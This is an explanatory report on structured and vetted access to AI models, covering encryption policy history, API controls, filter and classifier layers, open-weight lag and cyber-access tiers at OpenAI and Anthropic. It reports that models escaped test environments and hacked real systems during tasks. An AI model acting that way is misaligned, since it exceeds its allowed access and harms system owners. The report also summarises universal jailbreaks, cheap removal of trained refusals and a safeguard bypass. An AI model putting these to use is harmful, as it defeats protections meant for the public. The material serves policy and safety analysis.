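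American wiretap figures give some idea of how much access the police lost. Since 2000 the law has required the federal courts' annual wiretap report to count the cases in which investigators met encryption. The 2012 report was the first to record wiretaps they could not decrypt, of which there were four. In 2018 they met encryption in about 220 of the nearly 3,000 wiretaps that judges had authorised, and failed to decrypt about 190. Encryption therefore almost never defeated a wiretap for more than a decade after the policy ended, but the problem then grew quickly. The figures probably understate the problem, since investigators may not seek a wiretap on a service they know they cannot read.

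Baker believes that events have proved the NSA right. "The criminal misuse, the terrorist misuse, of really strong encryption is here," he told Jarvis and Martin, adding that the public was only starting to feel the effects. The later wiretap figures are consistent with this, but they do not show that key recovery would have prevented the harm, because the suspects who matter most could have used a product without it. Rotenberg drew the opposite lesson, because encryption now protects far more than email and credit cards, so a weakness in it would do more damage.

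Britain has since tried to compel companies to keep access to their customers' data. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a "technical capability notice" requiring it to keep the ability to hand over readable data. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature kept the keys to a customer's online backups and files on the customer's own devices, so Apple could not decrypt that data even when it received a lawful request. In February 2025, after the *Washington Post* reported that the government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access, Apple withdrew the feature in Britain.

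Apple challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance, and the government tried to keep even the existence of the case secret. In its judgment of 19 November 2026, the tribunal recounted what had since become public (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Six weeks later the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order. Apple's first claim lapsed when circumstances changed, and the company brought another in July 2026.

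The government argued that confirming it had given Apple an encryption notice would damage national security. The judges rejected this argument and confirmed that it had done so, remarking that anyone "with even a passing interest" already knew, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*. They did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and expect to hear that case in the first half of 2027. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson, who said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and compared it to a judge's power to authorise a search of a criminal's home.

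Without the feature, Apple holds the keys to most of what its British customers store with it and can use them when the law requires. This is close to what Gore proposed in 1996, with a private company as the key holder. But American companies could refuse key recovery then if they gave up some exports, and their customers at home could buy other products. Apple received an order it could not legally discuss, and its British customers lost a protection it still offers elsewhere.

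Officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew that the police had access to one. Denning and Baker had said much the same about Clipper phones. As with Clipper, anyone who wants to avoid such access can encrypt a file before uploading it.

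## GPT-3 and structured access: using a model without holding it

Customers can encrypt files before uploading them to Apple because Apple only has to store them. A company that offers an AI model only through an API needs requests in readable form so the model can process them, which lets the company inspect every request. In June 2020 OpenAI, the American company that later released ChatGPT, chose API-only access for its new language model, GPT-3.

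### What OpenAI sold

GPT-3 continued whatever text a user gave it. A user could type a few English sentences with their French translations, add one more English sentence, and get its translation. OpenAI published a paper about the model but kept its 175 billion weights private and offered developers access only through an API.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. Sales would help pay for its research. The models were so expensive to run that few small companies could have used the weights, so an API would reach more people. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by narrowing or withdrawing access, which it could not do once people had downloaded a model. In 2019 it had worried that people would use an earlier model, GPT-2, for disinformation, and had at first released only the smaller versions.

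Only the last reason concerned safety, and it favoured the choice that also made money. The rules OpenAI set for customers are better evidence that the worry about safety was genuine, because they cost it business. Developers had to apply to join a private test. Before launching a product, they had to pass a review of how risky and open-ended it was, who would use it and how the developer would deal with misuse. OpenAI was most wary of products that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject. Developers could make approval more likely by limiting the topics or the length of the text, or by having a person check the output. OpenAI promised to cut off applications used for harassment, spam or deception.

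A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have passed OpenAI's review. Its developer could put a few sample questions and answers before each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declined a question about politics. GPT-3 would then usually continue the pattern. OpenAI could see the text sent to its servers, so it could in theory notice if the developer later dropped the restriction.

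Despite the rules, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access by September 2020 (OpenAI, 2020). Six months later, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 apps were using the model, which produced 4.5 billion words a day.

In November 2021 OpenAI ended the waiting list for developers in the countries it served. It still reviewed applications before launch and monitored their use, and OpenAI (2021) listed nine kinds of forbidden content, including malware, spam and political campaigning. The company also banned adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, so the ban covered both.

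### Lending the tool and keeping the information

Toby Shevlane, a researcher at Oxford, developed a general theory of this kind of arrangement in *Structured Access* (2022). The paper defines structured access as a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system that prevents the user from using the system harmfully and from getting around the limits by altering or copying it.

The theory starts from the fact that a trained model is both information and a tool. It is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and on a suitable computer it can write essays or sort messages. A developer can let millions of people use the model without giving any of them the file. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

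A developer who wants to prevent harm starts with use controls, which are limits on who may use the model, for what and how often. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, and others are rules around it, such as checking a customer's identity. Neither kind works for long if users have the model file. A user can train the model further until it stops refusing, and an approved customer can give a copy to someone the developer would have rejected. So the developer also needs controls on modification and copying, and the simplest is not to release the file. Clipper's designers kept its cipher secret for a similar reason, to stop people from building compatible phones without government access.

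Shevlane considers whether a developer could instead publish part of what it knows. This works for facts. For example, a government can announce how many warheads it has without revealing where they are. It works badly for instructions, because the same instructions serve good and bad purposes. Shevlane argues that there is "no sweet spot" between knowing too little to use the technology at all and knowing enough to use it for any purpose.

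Microsoft's researchers ran into this problem with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried that it produced offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it in full and get the offensive replies too.

### What happens to one request

Suppose a chemistry student asks a commercial AI model how a particular reaction works. The details differ between companies, but the request typically meets these controls:

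1. **Account.** The student logs in, so the provider can tie the request to a customer. It can limit how many requests the account sends, and can reserve some abilities for people who have proved who they are.
2. **Check on the request.** A separate, usually smaller model called a classifier judges whether the request belongs to a forbidden category, such as help with chemical weapons.
3. **The model.** Its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests, so it may refuse one that the classifier let through.
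4. **Check on the answer.** A classifier also examines the answer and can stop it before the student sees it.
5. **Log.** The provider keeps a record and can search it for patterns that a single request would not reveal.
6. **Response.** The provider can warn the customer, suspend the account or change the filters for everyone.

The layers are useful because each one sometimes fails. OpenAI let SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. In one misuse test, an early version with the separate biology classifiers switched off rarely refused the requests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Versions with all the normal safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused even without the classifiers.

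Providers also act on what they find in their records. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development, and it blocked the use. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stressed that the company did so voluntarily and saw no legal guardrails that would have required it.

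### Why limits in a downloaded model are weaker

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing its weights. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the research institute GovAI, sorts developers' current safeguards into five kinds. Two of them, monitoring and access control, depend on the developer running the service, so they are lost when users run the model themselves. The other three become easier to undo.

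| Control | On the provider's server | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing who may use the model | The provider can refuse or close an account | Anyone with the file can run it |
| Refusals trained into the model | The user can only try to talk round them | The user can train them away |
| Classifiers that check requests and answers | The provider runs them on each request | The user can leave them out |
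| Records of use | The provider keeps them | The developer has none |
| Fixing a weakness | One change protects every user's requests | Old copies keep the weakness |
| Withdrawing the model | Possible | Impossible |

Removing trained refusals is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. Shevlane listed early attempts to protect weights, including models that fail if altered or work only with a secret key, but called controlling a program on someone else's computer "an uphill struggle".

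A more promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and the user has nothing to unlock. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on language models by filtering out biology texts that people could use for harm. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. They still did poorly on those questions after up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments). If that held for larger models and more determined opponents, developers would have found something close to the middle setting that Shevlane thought impossible.

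*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues), which the UK AI Security Institute published in October 2026, is less encouraging. The researchers trained models on protein sequences instead of text and left out the proteins of viruses. The filtered models made worse predictions about viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect people, and largely kept their ability on other proteins. But further training on sequences from the missing virus families restored the lost ability. This took about $80 of computing time even for the largest model, which had three billion parameters.

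The results are compatible because the researchers studied different kinds of model and retrained them differently. Undoing the filter also took more resources for larger protein models, and leading language models are much larger still. Still, the protein result shows that a filter protects only while the missing material is hard to get. A filter also withholds the same knowledge from every user, whereas a provider that runs the model on its own server can answer a vaccine researcher and refuse a poisoner.

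### What ordinary users give up

People who hold a model's weights can run it offline, keep their queries private, and modify it as they like. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. A provider could offer a Māori speech service, but the communities would depend on the provider to keep it going and to respect their terms.

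API users can keep some of this freedom. Providers can let customers train a private version of a model on the provider's servers, as OpenAI already planned for GPT-3 when Shevlane was writing. The provider decides which changes to allow.

Users also have no guarantee that the model will behave tomorrow as it does today. SecureBio repeatedly gives models from ten developers a set of 542 biology prompts, some of which it considers harmful and others harmless. Most of the models behaved consistently between early October and early November 2026, but a chart in SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one of Anthropic's went from answering about 37 per cent of the harmless prompts to about 57 per cent. These prompts are harder than everyday questions because many are close to the boundary of what a provider might want to block, but biology students and researchers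 ask such questions in their work. In October, they could not have known that the model would answer more of them a month later.

A provider can also retire a model, raise its price or stop serving a country. A government can order a provider to withdraw a model, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. Users who have downloaded a model can keep running it in all these cases.

The loss of privacy affects everyone who uses the service, including people who never ask anything a provider would refuse. In May 2025, for example, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including from conversations users had chosen to erase. The order came in a copyright suit against OpenAI by the New York Times and other publishers. The court lifted the requirement to keep this output in the autumn. In November it ordered OpenAI to give the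 publishers' side 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute. A district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

Police can get logs with a warrant. In October 2025 Forbes reported that American investigators had obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user. They suspected the user of running child-abuse websites, and had learned of some of the person's prompts during undercover chats. The case shows why police value the records. But a log can contain what someone wrote long before anyone suspected them, whereas a wiretap captures only the calls people make after it starts. Shevlane thought providers could monitor use in ways that protect privacy, and listed how to do so among the questions that still needed work.

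### How well the server's limits hold

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by attacking them in search of universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

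Some safeguards had nevertheless become much harder to beat. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. Its expert broke the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the newer system's took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times as much effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. It also warns that whether a model answers is not a direct measure of danger, because the answer may be wrong or useless to a beginner.

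Biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects, and AISI often found the same systems much easier to break on other subjects. More capable models were not reliably safer either. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks in a public competition. AISI attributes the strength of a system's safeguards mostly to how much work the company has put into them.

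In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack the testers tried, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could both be jailbroken for far less. Strong safeguards at some companies do little to stop an attacker who can use another company's model.

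The seven hours and the $14,000 are the time and money needed to find a jailbreak, which attackers can then share. A provider can respond by blocking the jailbreak for everyone, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which saves attackers labour. The evidence suggests that a well-run server stops casual misuse and makes skilled misuse slower and more expensive, but does not shut out an expert with time and money.

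### How long the limits last

The server's limits matter less once people can download a model that is just as good. GPT-3's users had no such model for at least two years. In July 2022 an international group of researchers published BLOOM, a model of about the same size that anyone could download, but it did worse on many tests. In February 2023 Meta reported that a much smaller model in its LLaMA family beat GPT-3 on most of Meta's tests. Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved, but within about a week someone had posted them online, which illustrates Shevlane's warning that recipients pass information on. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, calls Meta's Llama 2, released in mid-2023, the first open model to come near the best closed ones.

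Open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

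The lag grows each day until someone releases a better open model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It has not fallen steadily. Raschka puts Llama 3.1, from 2024, at 71 days behind on its release, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days behind in early 2025. The big drop came between GPT-3 and 2024.

The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models did relatively worse on private tests than on public ones, which developers can study and train for. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months on general ability since January 2026 and a longer one in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model in cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

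| Source | What it measured | How far open-weight models lagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, summer 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

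AISI had measured a cybersecurity lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag on its tests has shortened. The lead of closed models may be larger than any of these figures, because companies often have stronger models that they have not yet released.

AISI calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use an ability that attackers cannot yet get cheaply and without supervision. Six months is enough to find and repair many software weaknesses if somebody does the work, but it is very little time to prepare a country for a new biological threat. Structured access on its own therefore delays misuse of a given ability, and the value of the delay depends on what people do during it.

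### The complaint that it concentrates power

Under structured access, a few companies decide what everyone else may do with the technology. They have a commercial interest in those decisions and may not have to explain them to anyone. Shevlane called this an obvious criticism and answered it in two ways.

One answer is that someone other than the companies could decide. A government could set the rules and require companies to apply them, much as it forbids shops to sell alcohol to children. Independent bodies could set standards, or a shared service could host many developers' models and decide access to them consistently. Toh and Jain propose that public regulators sort AI systems into three tiers, with open weights for models used for teaching and recorded, approved access for the most powerful ones.

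Shevlane also replies that publishing a model spreads less power than people suppose. People who download a model can use it as they like, but they have no say in how others use it. A community that wants to forbid some use of a published model cannot enforce the ban. Freely available technology can also favour people who already have power. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but police officers gain most from them because the law lets them make arrests. Workplace surveillance software likewise favours employers, because employees are in no position to use it on their bosses.

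This argument is persuasive for some technologies, such as facial recognition or surveillance software. It is less persuasive for a general-purpose model that writes, translates and programs, because such a model gives a person with few resources much of what a large staff gives a company. The argument also leaves out what users gain when they can leave. Someone who can download a rival model does not need a vote on a provider's rules, and a provider that knows this has a reason to keep its rules reasonable. The cassava farmers have no influence over how others use AI, but nobody can switch off the model on their phones.

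The proposal to have governments set the rules addresses the worry about unaccountable companies, but it raises the question of how far users trust the government. According to Gounder, Anthropic still made the decision itself when it blocked the five biology projects in 2026.

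## Vetted access to AI models with strong hacking skills

When Anthropic blocked the five biology projects, it could judge them by what the scientists had asked Claude to do. In computer security, a request is a much poorer guide to the user's purpose. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as reading other customers' records. People who want to repair the mistake and people who want to exploit it both have to find it first.

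### Why a filter cannot tell repair from attack

Suppose a programmer at a hospital asks an AI model to search the code of the hospital's booking system for vulnerabilities, and the model finds one. The programmer asks for a small program that exploits it, to check that the flaw is real and that the repair works. The programmer then asks the model to run the exploit on the live system, because it has settings the test copy lacks. A criminal who had obtained the same code could make the same three requests. The criminal has no permission, but a filter that examines only the requests cannot verify this, and the criminal can lie about it.

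Vetted access is a form of structured access in which people who prove their identity and purpose get capabilities that the provider refuses to others. OpenAI and Anthropic both began checking the user as well as the request in 2026. The same request can come from a hospital or a criminal, so a filter that checks only the request will either refuse some honest users or help some criminals. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code", and acknowledges that earlier restrictions had got in the way of honest work.

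### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with a new programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to get fewer refusals. Security teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the scheme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. The model could examine a compiled program for malicious code or flaws without its source code. OpenAI limited it to the highest tier, and at first to security companies, organisations and researchers it had vetted. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies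 that had joined the scheme, eight of them banks or investment firms.

By May there were three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared how they handled a request for a working demonstration of an attack on a publicly known flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers to help detect and repair the flaw. GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the demonstration but refuses to try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber accepts both requests. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

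In August OpenAI reorganised the tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general model without its usual filters, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often each model completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack.

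| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model itself was trained to refuse them. A provider can switch off a filter for one customer instantly, but it has to train another model to remove trained refusals. The test covers only the most dangerous kind of work, and OpenAI still recommends Blue to most defenders.

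Applicants have to identify themselves and describe their professional use of the model. OpenAI then monitors what they do. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small device required at login so that a stolen password alone is not enough.

### Mythos for a few, Fable for everyone

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities to release widely. It gave the model to about 40 organisations, a much smaller group than OpenAI was planning for, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* noted. Through this programme, Project Glasswing, the organisations used the model to find flaws in software that many other people depend on. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security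 program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026). Anthropic said a wider release would need safeguards against misuse that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

A week later Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with filters for high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests. When a filter caught a request, the service passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, which answered it. Users who set off a filter by mistake therefore got a worse answer instead of none, which made it easier for Anthropic to filter broadly, as it did. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, said in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the filters might also catch some legitimate security work.

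Members of Project Glasswing got Mythos 5, the less restricted version. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both versions three days after the launch, and they returned in July.

On 6 October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given approved security teams looser filters on its other models. The combined programme has three tiers with increasingly strict requirements. The table is based on Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*. A red team attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to test its defences.

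| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks, and writing the tools for them | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
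| Main proof | Identity or business registration, a description of the work, secure logins | Also background checks, company-controlled devices, and evidence of skill or past work | Also permission to test such systems, and examples of work the Red Team tier blocks |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each application with the US government |

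Some uses stay forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Former Glasswing members moved into the top tier.

### What a check on the user controls

OpenAI wrote in May that wider access would require more confidence about who is using the model, what systems they are targeting, and whether they have permission. A passport or a business registration establishes who the user is. To check targets and permission, both companies depend mostly on what applicants declare and on watching what they do afterwards.

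Providers need records to monitor how customers use these models. Anthropic requires members to let it keep their data, except for some organisations it has already exempted. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit the most permissive models for customers who want no records kept. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) described the bargain as closer surveillance in exchange for Claude without its filters. The records create a risk that most API users do not face, because a security team's conversations may describe flaws that nobody has repaired yet. Anyone who stole them would have a list of places to attack. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep this data in cloud storage that they control.

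Vetting also makes an approved account worth stealing, and most of the security rules address this. Anthropic makes the lowest tier replace its API keys (the passwords programs use to send requests) at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 that tier can no longer use long-lived keys. If an organisation in a higher tier exceeds its permitted number of users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

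These rules do little about an approved employee who turns dishonest. In *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form it was using in late November, OpenAI writes that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and claims only that they reduce the risk when combined with its other safeguards. That claim is reasonable, because an attacker now has to steal an account, bribe someone or build a convincing false business instead of simply opening an account, which takes time and leaves evidence.

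Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving on its own. In the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped from test environments and in some cases hacked real systems while pursuing a task, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). A permissive model used by an honest security team could do the same, with fewer refusals to stop it. OpenAI told Daybreak customers to run its models in isolated environments and to define which systems the models may access.

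### What the defenders found

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). More than 33,000 have so far been rated critical or high severity. The figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher.

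OpenAI reports that its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. An attacker could have combined them to break out of one of V8's protective barriers. Google fixed the main one. OpenAI also says the model found more than 400 flaws in a widely used operating system that could let an attacker gain extra privileges.

Finding many flaws is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Some security experts told Axios in April that many of the vulnerabilities AI tools find are neither new nor easy to exploit. Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on 8 October that Glasswing had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced the risk enough. Neither company has a count of the attacks its scheme prevented, and such a count would be hard to produce.

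The time available for repairs is short. Open-weight models usually lag by four to seven months in cybersecurity. If that held for Mythos Preview, the partners' head start, which began in April, ended between August and November.

### Wrong refusals and people left out

Neither company appears to have published how often it refuses honest users, so the evidence comes mostly from what the companies and their customers have acknowledged. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Two months later, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said that the filters on its public models "block most cyber work", though its guide says that ordinary code review and known repairs do not need special access. Approved users can still be refused. GPT-5.5-Cyber,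 OpenAI's most permissive model in May, failed to complete about 43 per cent of the advanced requests in the August test, and security researchers had complained about its refusals. Anthropic said in July guidance that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to block some legitimate work by approved users.

Anthropic gives independent researchers less access than OpenAI does. Anthropic limits them to its lowest tier, however good their record, while OpenAI says approved individuals can have either Blue or Red. A researcher who works alone and reports flaws for a reward can therefore use Mythos to analyse and confirm a flaw, but not for the more aggressive testing that a company's red team can do.

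Small firms can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier, but they need more paperwork than established ones. A recognised testing company can show a single credential, such as an accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with professional certificates, and supply a recent report or a client reference. It also needs background checks and devices it controls, which are routine for a bank but a burden for a three-person company. The firm then needs separate approval to use the model for its customers. Anthropic does not yet approve any product that lets customers type their own requests to the model.

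Access for foreign organisations is less clear. Anthropic has admitted organisations from more than 15 countries, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. But a foreign electricity company that wants Anthropic's top tier has to accept a review involving the US government. Some governments, even allied ones, may not want to tell Washington about the weak points of their electricity grids.

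Both companies have also tried to reach defenders who would never apply. OpenAI has promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months for local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others. Anthropic offers open-source projects free scans, and in August it put Mythos 5 into its own security product (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). The product's users benefit from the model but have much less freedom to direct it, so Anthropic has less need to know who they are.

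### The complaint about kingmakers

For decades, security companies competed mainly on their staff, data and equipment. In June Axios argued that they now also compete on access to models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI help decide who gets it. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Selective access also benefits the providers commercially, because they can sell their most alarming product while presenting the restriction as responsible.

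OpenAI replies that it does not want the role. In its April announcement, the company said it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised objective criteria that software could increasingly apply. Fouad Matin, a researcher at the company, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". Anthropic defends itself by saying that it had no safeguards good enough for a general release and that it has widened access in stages. It has since moved from choosing partners to publishing requirements that anyone can read.

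Published criteria make favouritism harder, and a two-day identity check is open to far more people than a list of 40 organisations. But the companies keep their power, because they write the criteria and judge the harder cases themselves. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and an applicant it refuses can reapply after seven days, but the same company decides again. A refused defender could go to the other company or download an open-weight model. But attackers can download that model too, so a defender using it loses the head start that vetted access was meant to give.

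### The schemes in December 2026

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which it found "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, as CyberScoop quoted. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the pause on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also proposed new laws for AI companies. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. It separately decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

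OpenAI had made a similar choice in August, when it delayed its Astra model after it showed what the company classed as critical hacking ability in safety tests. OpenAI has since released Astra models, including GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Daybreak remains open to applicants.

Anthropic's pause covers general release, and the company promises approved members of its verification programme new models as they arrive. If it gives those members a model while the public waits, the gap between vetted and ordinary users will widen, and how long the public waits will depend on how soon Anthropic thinks its filters are good enough.

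## The June 2026 order against Anthropic: government control through the provider

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government decided who could use Anthropic's models and when, a decision Anthropic normally makes. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off every customer to comply. Officials had no copy of either model and no technical means of stopping them, so they used export law against Anthropic, the only company that could.

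### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" for the most capable new models. A developer could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and officials would help choose those partners. The director of the NSA, the agency that designed Clipper's cipher, would decide which models qualified, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. One clause stated that nothing in the section authorised a mandatory licence for releasing an AI model.

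Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the framework existed. They share one underlying model, but Mythos, the version for Project Glasswing partners, has fewer filters. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and had approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters, in the Miami Herald, 2026).

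### The letter of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past one of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary and other officials about it, according to press reports relayed in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. The administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

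At 5:21 on Friday evening, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The department can use such a letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, with no public notice or comment period. Officials had used these letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

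Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", and he threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience (Bloomberg, republished in News Times, 2026). The term "foreign person" covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Under a rule on "deemed exports", giving such a person controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to foreign students and workers in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

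### Why every customer lost access

Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreigners from Americans by their requests. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. Suppose an Indian engineer on a work visa shares an office in Chicago with an American colleague. Their requests reach Anthropic from the same network, perhaps under the same company account, and do not show which of them is American. Other people used Fable through another firm's software and had no Anthropic account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised its clients to look for tools that might have switched to the new model automatically.

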